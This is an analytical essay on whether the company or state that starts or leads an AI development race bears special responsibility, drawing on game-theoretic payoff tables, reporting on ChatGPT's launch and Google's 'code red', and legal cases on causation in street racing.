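# Special responsibility of the leader or initiator in an AI development race

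## What an AI race is, and why its participants claim the same excuse

In an AI race, developers of artificial intelligence speed up or accept more risk because they fear that a rival will reach the same goal first. The racers may be companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, or states, chiefly the United States and China. A racer criticized for its speed usually answers that it has no real choice, because the others would carry on without it. Every racer can give this answer, but people disagree about whether it excuses them all equally. The doubtful cases are the developer that started or escalated the race and the developer that is ahead.

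The problem is easiest to see with two developers, each of which says it would slow down if the other did. Real companies have come close to saying so. In January 2026 the journalist Emily Chang asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he replied "I think so". New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) includes the exchange. In June Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes the passage. Both statements can be sincere, yet neither company may ever slow down, because each is waiting for the other. Someone who thinks the pace is dangerous then has to decide whether to blame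 both companies, neither, or one more than the other.

Some critics doubt Anthropic's sincerity. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump, accused the company of warning about catastrophe and then racing ahead, and the AI researcher Gary Marcus told people not to expect a pause that the company had no plan to take, as Outlook Business reported. Anthropic's promise is easy to make because its condition is so strict. According to Fortune (2026), the condition requires several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop on the same terms.

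### The terms

Motive separates a race from ordinary competition. A company that releases a model early because customers will pay for it is competing, but one that cuts a month from safety testing because it expects a rival to release first is racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a narrower test, under which an actor races when its main aim in AI development is to be the first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. By that test, the paper found no race to AGI under way in 2025, because governments were investing fairly little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between labs and countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models.

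Under the broader definition, participants in a race need only fear a rival and change their pace or caution because of it. The evidence that companies do this comes from 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, who wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The evidence for states is weaker. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, though it may feel compelled to if the American story of a race takes hold.

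The initiator is the actor whose move starts a race or sharply escalates one already under way. OpenAI is the usual candidate because it launched ChatGPT in November 2022. The leader is the actor with the most capable system at a given time, whether or not that system has been released. A follower is any racer behind the leader, such as a lab whose best model matches what the leader had six months ago. One company may be both initiator and leader, and it remains the initiator even if it loses the lead.

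Arguments about racing often confuse three senses of "responsibility". Causal responsibility means having contributed to an outcome, whether or not one is to blame. A company whose new product leads a rival to shorten its testing is causally responsible in part for the shorter testing, even if nobody could have foreseen it. Blameworthiness means deserving criticism for a past act, given what one knew and could have done. The same company may deserve blame if its own staff predicted the rival's reaction and it had a good alternative. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to act from now on, which can exist without past fault. For example, an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a widely used system ought to warn its users, even if someone else made the flaw.

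### The symmetry claim

The symmetry claim is the claim that all racers are under the same pressure and so have the same excuse and the same duties. As an argument it runs:

1. Each racer faces the same pressure: if it slows, a rival moves ahead.
2. Pressure of that kind excuses racing, or at least reduces the blame for it.
3. Slowing alone would not make the world safer.
4. So all racers have the same excuse, and none owes more than the others.

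Racers and sympathetic observers have already stated most of this argument. The employees' statement is a fairly plain version of premise 1. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a paper about who controls frontier AI, states premise 3 almost word for word: a company that stops on its own may lose its position and the results of several years' work, and the world would be no safer. The paper also comes close to premise 2, since it accepts the companies' claim that none can slow down alone and says the honest response is not to blame them for it.

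How much premise 2 can support depends on the kind of pressure the racers face. The leading labs could in theory slow their progress at any time, as ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) points out, but competition, coming stock-market listings and a White House that does not want to lose its edge over China all push the other way. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the plan by Anthropic's chief executive, similarly separates what the company will do alone, which is to admit outside evaluators, from limits on the pace of progress, which it leaves to coordination among companies and then among states. A lab can therefore slow down alone but would lose something by doing so, and an excuse based on that loss can be stronger for one racer than for another. The excuse is stronger the more the racer stands to lose, and weaker the more the racing threatens people outside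 the race or if the racer left ways to lower the pressure unused.

The conclusion also makes two claims. "The same excuse" concerns blame for what racers have already done and rests on premises 1 and 2, while "none owes more" concerns what they should do next and rests on premises 1 and 3. Initiators and leaders therefore pose problems for different parts of the argument.

Premises 1 and 2 may not hold for an initiator. When it made its first move, the pressure it now cites may have been weak or absent, in which case it did not face what its rivals faced later. If its own move created that pressure, "we had no choice" is a weaker excuse. A first move could plausibly have this effect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an actor that races can convince its opponent that racing is necessary, so that the belief in a race brings one about. These points do not establish that the initiator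 has a special duty today, because it might have behaved badly in the past and now be no better placed than anyone else to repair the damage.

A leader's position casts doubt on premises 1 and 3, even if the leader has done nothing wrong. A company with a lead can slow down for a while and still be ahead, which no follower can do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critical reply to Amodei, noted that Anthropic was "currently winning that AI race" when its chief executive called for slower progress. If the leader does slow down, the most capable system in the world may arrive later, or with more safety work behind it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for an American lead over China partly because the country could "cash in" some of the lead to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, doubt that the current administration would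 treat safety as an important goal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, holds that a leading company has more power to pull others toward safer practice, and also that being ahead accelerates the field. In both cases the leader's conduct affects the other participants, contrary to premise 3.

### Two payoff tables

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives the labs' predicament its usual name. In a prisoner's dilemma each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, and yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. With developers A and B, and A's payoff first in each pair, it looks like this:

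| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by racing. A does better by racing either way, and B can reason the same way, so both race and get 1 each, though both would have got 3 by being careful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these numbers at one stage of their argument, and warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

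The payoff for racing alone could be 2 instead of 4, because a lone racer also risks building something it cannot control, and because being first may bring less power than the racer hoped.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt. A now does best to be careful if B is careful, but still does best to race if B races. Mutual care and mutual racing are both stable, so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let *q* be A's estimate of the probability that B will be careful. Care is then worth 3*q* to A, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, so care is better when *q* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 3*q*, which is more than 3*q* at every value of *q*.

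Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach an assurance game in a different way. They cut the payoff for racing alone only to 3, arguing that rivals can steal or copy a leader's models and that a small lead may not bring domination. They also raise the payoff for mutual care to 5, arguing that cooperation has benefits of its own. This second change matters because without it, racing alone and mutual care would both have a payoff of 3. Racing would then never do worse than care and would do better whenever the rival races, so even a slight doubt about the rival would lead a self-interested developer to race.

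Pressure is a weaker excuse in the assurance game than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer that raced can say that racing was its better choice whatever its rival did, and that only something that changed the payoffs, such as a treaty or a law, could have made care the better choice. In the assurance game, racing is the better choice only for a developer that thinks its rival is likely enough to race. The developer then has to defend that belief and explain what it did to check it or to reassure its rival. The excuse weakens if the developer formed the belief carelessly or made it true by its own conduct.

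Taken literally, the promise "we would slow down if they did" fits the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a self-interested developer would race even against a rival it knew to be careful, so the promise would be false unless some agreement bound the developer as well. But saying this is weak evidence of which game a developer is in, because in both tables a developer that secretly means to race does better against a careful rival (4 or 2, instead of 1) and so has a motive to make the promise anyway. This lends some support to the suspicions of Sacks and Marcus, and it is why Anthropic's demand for verification matters.

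Which table is closer to the truth depends largely on how dangerous racing is. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled identical developers who either follow safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them makes a developer *s* times as fast but brings a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Two reckless developers therefore reach the prize for finishing first *s* times sooner than two careful ones, and keep it with probability 1 − *p*. If that prize dwarfs all other revenue, both developers do better by being careful when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, which for *s* = 1.5 means a risk above about 33%. But developers in the model imitate whoever is doing well, and at that speed careful behaviour spreads only when the risk exceeds about 78%. Between those figures recklessness spreads even though everyone would gain from care, and Han and colleagues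 call only this middle band a dilemma. At lower risks recklessness is better for all the developers, and at higher risks care spreads without regulation.

With the same payoffs, the border between the two tables falls inside the middle band. A reckless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half, so racing alone is the better choice as long as 2*s*(1 − *p*) is greater than 1, which at the same speed means a risk below about 67%. Below that threshold the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above it they are in an assurance game, though racing remains the safer bet until the risk rises further.

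*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with a similar dependence on risk. In a single round, two unsafe players earn 2 each and two safe players earn 1 each, so there is a dilemma only when the risk that unsafe play builds up over the whole race is counted. Over a full race, two safe players expect 59 each and two unsafe players expect 68 × (1 − *p*) each, where *p* is the risk from playing unsafe throughout. Two safe players therefore do better than two unsafe players once *p* exceeds about 13%. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds the same ordering in a model where two firms adjust their speed continuously: racing is the only stable pattern when the hazard is low, racing and pacing are both stable when it is moderate, and only pacing is stable when it is high.

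The percentages depend on the models' assumptions and are not estimates for real AI, but they do limit when the excuse applies. A developer that pleads the prisoner's dilemma has to hold that racing is dangerous enough that everyone would be better off without it, yet safe enough that a developer gains by racing when the others don't. The more serious a company says the danger is, the harder it is to maintain that racing alone would benefit it.

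Both tables are symmetric by construction, so neither can show whether an initiator or a leader has a different responsibility from the other participants. If *u*<sub>A</sub>(*x*, *y*) is A's payoff when A does *x* and B does *y*, then in both tables B's payoff in that case is *u*<sub>A</sub>(*y*, *x*), so swapping the names changes nothing. Any excuse that A can draw from the table is therefore also available to B. The developers move at the same time and start from the same position, so neither is an initiator or a leader. The payoffs also include only the developers' own gains and losses, not what they owe to everybody else.

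One difference between A's and B's payoffs can be enough to break the pattern. If A is far enough ahead to keep most of its position while it slows, its payoff for being careful alone might rise from 0 to 2, while B's stays at 0. In the assurance game, A then does better by being careful whatever B does, and B, knowing this, does best to be careful too. In the prisoner's dilemma the result is worse, because B still gains by racing. A's best reply is to be careful, so the leader slows while the follower races on.

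## What it means to start a race: ChatGPT, Google's "code red" and what came before

The payoff tables start with two developers already competing and leave out how the race began. Popular accounts differ on who started the present one. According to Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world*, OpenAI "accidentally started an arms race" when it released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Meyer (2023), in *Microsoft took a chance by igniting the AI race*, names Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. Both may be right, because "starting a race" can mean several things, and no single company did all of them.

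### From unreleased chatbots to Bard

Google had working chatbots well before ChatGPT. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but decided it was too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, which carried an April 2023 New York Times report. A later chatbot, LaMDA, became famous in the summer of 2022, when a Google engineer claimed it was sentient. That August, Google let consumers try a limited version through an app. Meta was somewhat bolder. It released a chatbot called BlenderBot the same month and Galactica, a tool that summarized scientific research, in November, but withdrew Galactica after three days of criticism, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023), a reprint of a Washington Post report.

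OpenAI had spent most of 2022 preparing a more capable model, GPT-4, for release early the next year. In mid-November its executives changed plans and gave staff two weeks to release a chatbot based on an older model. Some executives feared that rivals would release chatbots first, and they also wanted user feedback, according to Kevin Roose's reporting for The New York Times, which Tony (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* ChatGPT came out thirteen days later and had more than a million users within five days.

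Within nine days, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had decided to prepare a range of AI products immediately, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel of senior executives, to give up its usual caution. In December, Grant and Metz reported that management had declared a "code red" and had moved staff from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help develop and release AI products. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, returned for several meetings at Pichai's invitation and approved plans to add more chatbot features to search. By January, Google intended to unveil more than 20 new products during the year, the Deccan Herald reported.

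On 7 February 2023, Microsoft released a version of its search engine, Bing, that used OpenAI's technology. The speed of the release caught Google off guard, according to Mollman (2023). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the same month but did not open it to users until 21 March.

In a podcast interview, Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), Pichai later said "I did not issue a code red", but added that other people had probably sent emails saying there was one. Meyer (2023), in *Google’s search dominance made it complacent*, noted that Pichai did not deny that a code red had happened. Who chose the words matters little, since Pichai said in the Hard Fork interview that he was asking teams to move with urgency.

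### Faster work and weaker checks

A company can hurry without taking more risk, for example by moving staff from one project to another. Much of what reporters found at Google in those months shows only that it was hurrying. In *Google's 'Wartime' Urgency to Chase ChatGPT Shakes Up Culture*, Victor described managers asking for "Bard speed", which meant finishing a feature in about a week when it might once have taken a quarter. Legal reviews of new features could start and end in a day, perhaps because the lawyers looked less closely, or only because they spent less time waiting. It is similarly unclear whether the "green lane", a fast track through the company's fairness and ethics reviews, made those reviews less thorough. Pichai told Hard Fork that its purpose was to remove the bottlenecks of a large company and that the commitment to safety work was unwavering.

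Google also planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept and to find ways for teams developing AI to conduct their own reviews, according to slides that The New York Times reviewed. Michael quoted these passages on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Deccan Herald reported that Google's priorities for its planned chatbot version of search included accuracy and safety, but that it set a lower bar for other products, where it would try to curb problems such as toxicity and misinformation rather than prevent them. Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told a meeting in December that a fairness score of 80 or 85% might be enough for a launch, and that products need not reach 99%. Engineers still had to reach 100% in child safety. These figures come from *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried by Insurance Journal.

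The people involved disagree about what happened just before Bard's release. Two reviewers on Gennai's team recommended blocking it, and people familiar with the process told The New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment should go ahead, that she had added risks to the document, and that a group of senior leaders made the decision. Pichai said that Google had deliberately launched Bard with one of its smaller models. The slides are better evidence of weaker checks than this episode because they set out the company's own plans and do not depend on anyone's memory of a dispute.

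It is uncertain how cautious Google had been before ChatGPT. Grant and Metz noted that chatbots are badly suited to showing advertisements, which brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue, so the company also had a commercial reason to wait. Timnit Gebru, whom Google had pushed out as co-leader of its Ethical AI team in 2020, thought it had lacked a strong enough business reason to risk its reputation. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. ChatGPT made waiting a greater commercial risk for Google, which then relaxed checks that had never been very strict.

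Ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned about the company's planned chatbot some ten months before Bard came out, which puts their warnings in the spring of 2022. That summer, after previewing OpenAI's newest model, chief executive Satya Nadella pushed every product team to adopt AI. In October the company moved most members of a large technology ethics team to other groups. All of this happened before ChatGPT was public, so its success cannot be the cause. It may help explain later events, such as a March 2023 email in which a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, called it a "fatal error" to worry now about things the company could fix later.

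### Four tests for an initiator

An initiator might be the developer that moved first, the one that most changed what other developers did, the one that meant to start a race, or the one that broke a restraint the others were observing. The table applies these tests to five candidates. Scaling means training successive versions of the same kind of model with more data and computing power, as OpenAI did with its GPT models up to GPT-3 in 2020.

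| Candidate | Moved first | Changed others most | Meant to start a race | Broke a restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's founding, 2010 | Yes | Only over many years | No sign of it | No |
| OpenAI's founding, 2015 | No | Only over many years | Meant to compete, at most | No |
| Scaling of GPT models, to 2020 | No | Somewhat | No sign of it | No clear case |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | No | Yes | Probably not | In part |
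| Microsoft's new Bing, 2023 | No | Less than ChatGPT | Comes closest | Yes, in search |

Timing is a poor test of who started the race, because a first move starts a race only if somebody reacts to it. Timing alone would make the initiator DeepMind, the London laboratory that Demis Hassabis co-founded in 2010. Goldman (2025) recalls in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* that Google bought it in 2014 for roughly $500 million. Meta's BlenderBot came out three months before ChatGPT, but hardly anyone thinks that Meta started the race, because the public found BlenderBot dull and no rival is known to have sped up in response.

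Judged by its effect on rivals, ChatGPT easily counts as starting a race, at least over a period of months. Google rewrote its plans, Meta's employees circulated memos asking for faster approval of AI products, and the Chinese company Baidu prepared to release a chatbot in March. An article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, says the release of ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment". OpenAI's earlier models had no such effect on Google. Pichai said Google had been following GPT-2 and GPT-3 and knew how good the people behind them were, but there is no report of a code red over either model.

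Over a longer period the answer is less clear. If worry about DeepMind helped create OpenAI, then DeepMind is a distant cause of ChatGPT. So is Google, whose researchers published the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, in 2017. Counting every such contribution would make much of the field initiators. It is better to count only changes in pace or caution that come from fear of a rival. Publishing the transformer would then not count, because it enabled other companies to build chatbots without making them afraid to wait.

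The US Justice Department gave Microsoft more of the credit for Google's code red. In its suit against Google for monopolizing search, it argued that Google stopped hesitating and declared a code red as soon as Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and its plans for Bing became public, as Fortune (2023) reported from the trial. The dates fit ChatGPT better, since Grant and Metz reported the code red in December and the new Bing appeared in February. The department also had a reason to stress Bing, because its case was stronger if Google improved its products only when another search engine threatened it. Still, Bing did add pressure. By April, Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing as the search engine on its phones.

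The test of intent is harder to apply, because a company that wants to win would usually prefer its rivals not to compete. OpenAI's executives wanted to avoid being upstaged, which is a motive for moving early but not for making others move. According to Roose's column, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked its president, Greg Brockman, to delete a tweet saying that ChatGPT had reached two million users, because he thought it unwise to advertise such growth. That hardly looks like an attempt to provoke anyone. Microsoft comes closest to meeting the test, since Nadella openly welcomed a response from Google, but he wanted a contest over search, and nothing suggests that he wanted Google to lower its safety standards. Public statements are also weak evidence of intent. Competition Policy International's *Google Says AI ‘Not A Race’ As Microsoft Launches Upgrades* reported that in May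 2023, while Google was quickly releasing AI products, Pichai objected in a newspaper article to people who saw "just a competitive AI race".

Breaking a restraint sounds like the most serious of the four charges, but it applies only if the others could have done the same, held back at least partly because of the risks, and would probably have kept holding back. Google could probably have released a comparable chatbot. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told The Washington Post that the technology behind ChatGPT was not necessarily better than Google's or Meta's. Google had also held Meena back because of its risks. It is much less certain that Google would have kept waiting. According to Blake Lemoine, the engineer who had made the claim about sentience, Google had planned to release LaMDA fully by the end of 2022, and Pichai said in 2025 that the company would probably have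 launched a chatbot a few months later anyway.

Meta had already released BlenderBot and, for three days, Galactica, so not all of OpenAI's competitors were holding back. OpenAI also broke no agreement, because the companies had none. But ChatGPT did end a habit of caution among the largest companies, which had been nervous since 2016, when Microsoft withdrew a chatbot called Tay within a day because users had taught it to make racist remarks. OpenAI had never really shared that caution. A Google employee told The Washington Post that the public saw OpenAI as newer, with "fewer sins to pay for". Microsoft had shared it, and was more open to blame than OpenAI for putting a chatbot in web search, where people expect correct answers. Some of its own staff argued that a search engine was a particularly bad place for a chatbot that sometimes gave false answers.

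DeepMind was first, ChatGPT had the largest effect, and Microsoft came closest to wanting a race. Which company counts as the "initiator" depends on the purpose of the label. Effect is the right test of causal responsibility, and by that test OpenAI initiated the rush to release chatbots. But this doesn't settle who is to blame, because a company can have an enormous effect by luck, when the public happens to love a product that its own staff thought boring, as some of OpenAI's did. Whether a company intended to start a race and whether it broke existing restraint are better guides to blame, and on both the case against OpenAI is weaker than its effect on Google would suggest.

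### The regress objection

One objection is that everyone on the list was reacting to someone else. Google hurried because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had rushed out because it feared other companies' chatbots. OpenAI grew out of earlier quarrels among wealthy technologists over whether AI would harm the world. The Barrington Hills Observer (2023) described how such disputes led the participants to form their own laboratories, and each split produced more competition. World Trade Scanner's *Ego, Fear and Money* adds that the people who said they feared AI most were among the most determined to build it. Cade Metz wrote *Genius Makers*, a history of the field, before ChatGPT, and its publisher was already advertising it as the story of "a new kind of arms race".

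As an argument, the objection runs:

1. An initiator is a racer whose racing was not a response to anybody else's.
2. Every racer was responding to an earlier one.
3. So no racer is an initiator.

Someone might avoid the conclusion by denying premise 2 for the first developer. That leads back to DeepMind, but DeepMind had few serious rivals to race against in 2010, and its founding is too remote to explain why Google lowered its bar for new products twelve years later.

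The better reply is to give up premise 1. If two men are shoving each other and one draws a knife, he has escalated the fight no matter who shoved first. A race can likewise have several escalations, with someone responsible for each, and the definition of an initiator already allows for this by including anyone who sharply escalates a race under way. OpenAI's executives were already racing when they brought ChatGPT's launch forward for fear of their rivals, so on this view the launch made an existing race much fiercer.

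This also makes Google partly responsible. When news of the "recalibrated" risk came out, Altman tweeted that the word obviously meant "increase" and called the change disappointing. The complaint was somewhat hypocritical, since his product had caused the alarm, but he had a point. Google could have responded to ChatGPT by working faster while keeping its standards, as it did for child safety. OpenAI contributed to the pressure, but Google decided which checks to loosen. Commenters on Michael's post had much the same argument. One called Google the engine of competition, and another replied that no company could be expected to do nothing while a rival threatened its main source of revenue. The first then conceded that the engine had already been in place.

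The reply makes nearly every racer an initiator of something, but this doesn't revive the symmetry claim, because escalations differ in size. We can measure an escalation by comparing what the other companies did afterwards with what they had already been planning. By that measure, the same event can be large for one company and small for another. ChatGPT transformed Google's plans for 2023, but it changed much less at Microsoft, which had committed itself the summer before.

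It also matters whether a developer was responding to something that had happened or to something it expected. Google was responding to a product that millions of people were using, while OpenAI was responding to chatbots that its rivals had not yet released. OpenAI's fear was reasonable, given Google's reported plans for LaMDA. But if expected moves count as provocations, a developer can always find one. Two developers could each speed up because they expected the other to, and both could truthfully say they were only responding. Much of the regress depends on giving expected moves the same weight as actual ones.

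### OpenAI's own code red

Three years after the launch of ChatGPT, the roles were reversed. In November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which did very well on benchmarks, and made it available to much of its user base on the first day. In a memo to OpenAI's staff on 1 December, Altman declared a code red to improve ChatGPT. *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (Bloomberg, 2025) reported that he called for a "surge" and delayed work on advertising and autonomous agents. OpenAI launched a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reported that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, denied that the model was a direct result of the code red.

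There is much less evidence of weakened checks here than there was at Google in 2022. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo* reports that some employees asked for a later release so that the company could improve the model, but it does not say that they were worried about safety. OpenAI also slowed one line of work by putting off agents. The episode is good evidence that Google made OpenAI change its priorities, but not that OpenAI took more risk as a result.

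Judged by its effect on rivals, Google was now the initiator, though of a smaller escalation. It did not abandon any restraint, because by 2025 every large developer was releasing its models as products. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) judged that Gemini, with 900 million regular users, had overtaken ChatGPT in usefulness, while Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026) warned that public opinion about who is ahead shifts with each impressive release. If "initiator" meant whichever company had most recently alarmed its rivals, the initiator would change every few months and nobody could attach a lasting responsibility to the role.

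The label "initiator" is more useful when it is attached to an act. OpenAI remains the company that set off the rush of 2022, but its launch of ChatGPT explains less of the race as time passes. By December 2025, Google, Meta and Anthropic had each made three years of their own decisions about what to build and how fast. OpenAI's launch contributed to the pressure it felt that month, but so did all those later decisions.

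### The United States and China

The same tests give a less clear result for states. The early moves came mostly from American companies or American-owned DeepMind, and Quartz reports that China's technology giants reacted to ChatGPT by rushing to build their own chatbots. But one company's launch prompting others to compete does not show that the American government started a race between states, unless one holds it responsible for a launch that it did not order and, as far as anyone has reported, did not know about beforehand.

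In early 2023 the pressure on American companies was also mostly domestic. Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, told The Washington Post that people had expected China to push the United States, but that start-ups seemed to be pushing it instead. Each country's intent is uncertain. If American talk of a race did draw China into one, as Rendall and colleagues fear, the United States would have started that race partly by announcing it. The test of broken restraint barely applies, because it is hard to name a limit on AI development that either country observed on condition that the other did too.

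## Responsibility for a rival's reaction, and pleading a pressure one helped to create

OpenAI could say that Google alone is to blame for loosening its checks after ChatGPT, because Google's managers decided to do it. When OpenAI later had to hurry too, it could say that competition had left it little choice. These pleas are easy to confuse, but the first concerns blame for a rival's conduct and the second concerns blame for the initiator's own later conduct.

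### Does a free choice break the chain?

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré set out the case for the initiator in *Causation in the Law*. *Accountability and Intervening Agency* (Bazargan-Forward, 2016) quotes their principle, and judges in Britain and America accept versions of it. Under this principle, when a second person freely and knowingly does something that causes harm, and either intends the harm or recklessly risks it, the first person is normally not criminally responsible unless the two were acting together. Most of this fits Google in early 2023. Its managers were not working with OpenAI, and they had written down their plan to accept more risk.

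It is less clear that they acted freely in the relevant sense. Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, quotes a version of the principle by the jurist Glanville Williams, who makes an exception when the second person acts under pressure that the first person's conduct produced. Developers in a race cite this kind of pressure to excuse their own conduct. An initiator therefore has trouble claiming both that pressure excuses its conduct and that its rival reacted freely. If Google had a real choice despite the pressure, then OpenAI presumably had one too when it later came under pressure. If the pressure left nobody a real choice, then Google's reaction was not free and does not break the chain of responsibility leading back to OpenAI.

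Blomberg thinks a person can be fully to blame for an outcome even if it came about through someone else's completely free choice. In his example, Stringer wants his enemy Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the beloved of Omar, a violent robber who believes the death was an accident. Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting him to take revenge, and Omar freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so. Blomberg compares this with a case in which Stringer shoots Mouzone himself, with the same 80% chance of success. In both cases, Stringer makes a small movement of his lips or finger, intending and expecting it to kill Mouzone, and it does so in roughly the way he expected. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame in both cases, and that Omar is also fully to blame in the first. He cites a 1985 article on intervening agents by the philosopher Michael Zimmerman to support the view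 that foresight is what counts.

AI cases are rarely this clear, because companies hardly ever want their rivals to cause harm. According to Blomberg, someone who recklessly or negligently leads another person to do wrong can still be partly, but not fully, to blame for it.

His argument also assumes that luck can affect what we are to blame for. Someone who rejects that assumption would judge a company by the reactions it risked, whether or not any rival reacted. On that view, Meta would be no less to blame just because the public found its BlenderBot dull. If Meta and OpenAI had equally good reason to expect a reaction, they would be equally to blame for risking one.

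An initiator usually creates less risk than a rival that reacts badly, since its move leads to harm only if the rival reacts. Suppose a launch has a 50% chance of making one rival cut its testing, and the cut brings a 10% chance of a serious accident that full testing would have prevented. The launch then creates a 5% risk through that rival, half the risk the rival creates by cutting its testing. But Bazargan-Forward shows that an initiator can create more risk than any one person who reacts when several might do so, and many companies watch an important AI launch. With five such rivals, reacting independently, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 23%, more than twice the risk that any one of them creates by cutting its testing.

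Bazargan-Forward also argues that the person who acts last commits an extra wrong. If an employee carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer and a vandal takes it for a destructive joyride, the vandal wrongs both the owners of the damaged property and the employee, who may now have to pay for the damage. Altman's complaint about Google's "recalibrated" risk was a little like one the employee could make against the vandal. The comparison isn't exact, because the vandal needed the keys, while Google could have lowered its standards without ChatGPT. Even where the comparison holds, it does little to excuse the initiator, since the employee still owes the owners compensation if the vandal gets away.

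### Three drivers and two crashes

In three hypothetical cases, one driver chases another and hits a pedestrian. In the first, the lead driver dared the other, a stranger, to race while they were stopped at a red light. In the second, the lead driver issued no dare but accelerated hard, knowing that the man behind always gives chase. In the third, the lead driver was speeding and didn't notice that somebody had taken it as a challenge.

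All three drivers helped to cause the accident, but they are not equally to blame. The driver who issued the dare wanted a race, while the driver who expected the chase only accepted it as a consequence of going fast. The driver who noticed nothing is to blame for speeding, and shares the blame for the chase only if an attentive person would have expected it. A driver who expects a chase can also have a good reason to risk it, such as taking an injured passenger to hospital. The driver who issued the dare can hardly give a reason like that, because the dare was meant to start a race.

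American courts have disagreed about how far a street racer is responsible for a competitor's driving. In *Commonwealth v. Root*, two men raced at night on a rural Pennsylvania highway at 70 to 90 miles per hour, where the limit was 50. Root was in front as the road narrowed towards a bridge. His competitor swerved into the opposite lane to overtake, hit a truck head-on and died. A jury convicted Root of involuntary manslaughter, but the state's supreme court reversed the conviction. Chief Justice Jones (1961) agreed that Root had driven recklessly, but held that this was not a direct enough cause of the death, because the other man knew the danger and nothing Root did forced him to swerve. Justice Eagen dissented because he thought the attempt to pass was a natural and foreseeable response to a race that Root had helped to create.

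The Supreme Court of Iowa later sided with Eagen's view of causation. In *State v. McFadden*, Justice Allbee (1982) described a race through Des Moines in which McFadden repeatedly blocked another driver, Sulgrove, from passing. At times they drove side by side at 70 to 75 miles per hour. Sulgrove lost control, crossed into oncoming traffic and hit a car carrying a six-year-old girl, killing her and himself. McFadden's car touched neither of the others, but the court upheld his convictions for both deaths. Allbee held that it was enough that the deaths were a foreseeable result of McFadden's reckless racing. McFadden argued that Sulgrove had been speeding before they met and would have crashed anyway, but the court found that the trial judge had good evidence that Sulgrove drove faster and more recklessly once they were competing.

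Neither defendant clearly started the race. Root had accepted the dead man's challenge, and Sulgrove was already driving dangerously when he came up behind McFadden. Both defendants were in front for at least part of the race, so they are more like a leader that keeps racing than an initiator. A company that started a race would be in a weaker position than Root, who could at least say that the other man had suggested it.

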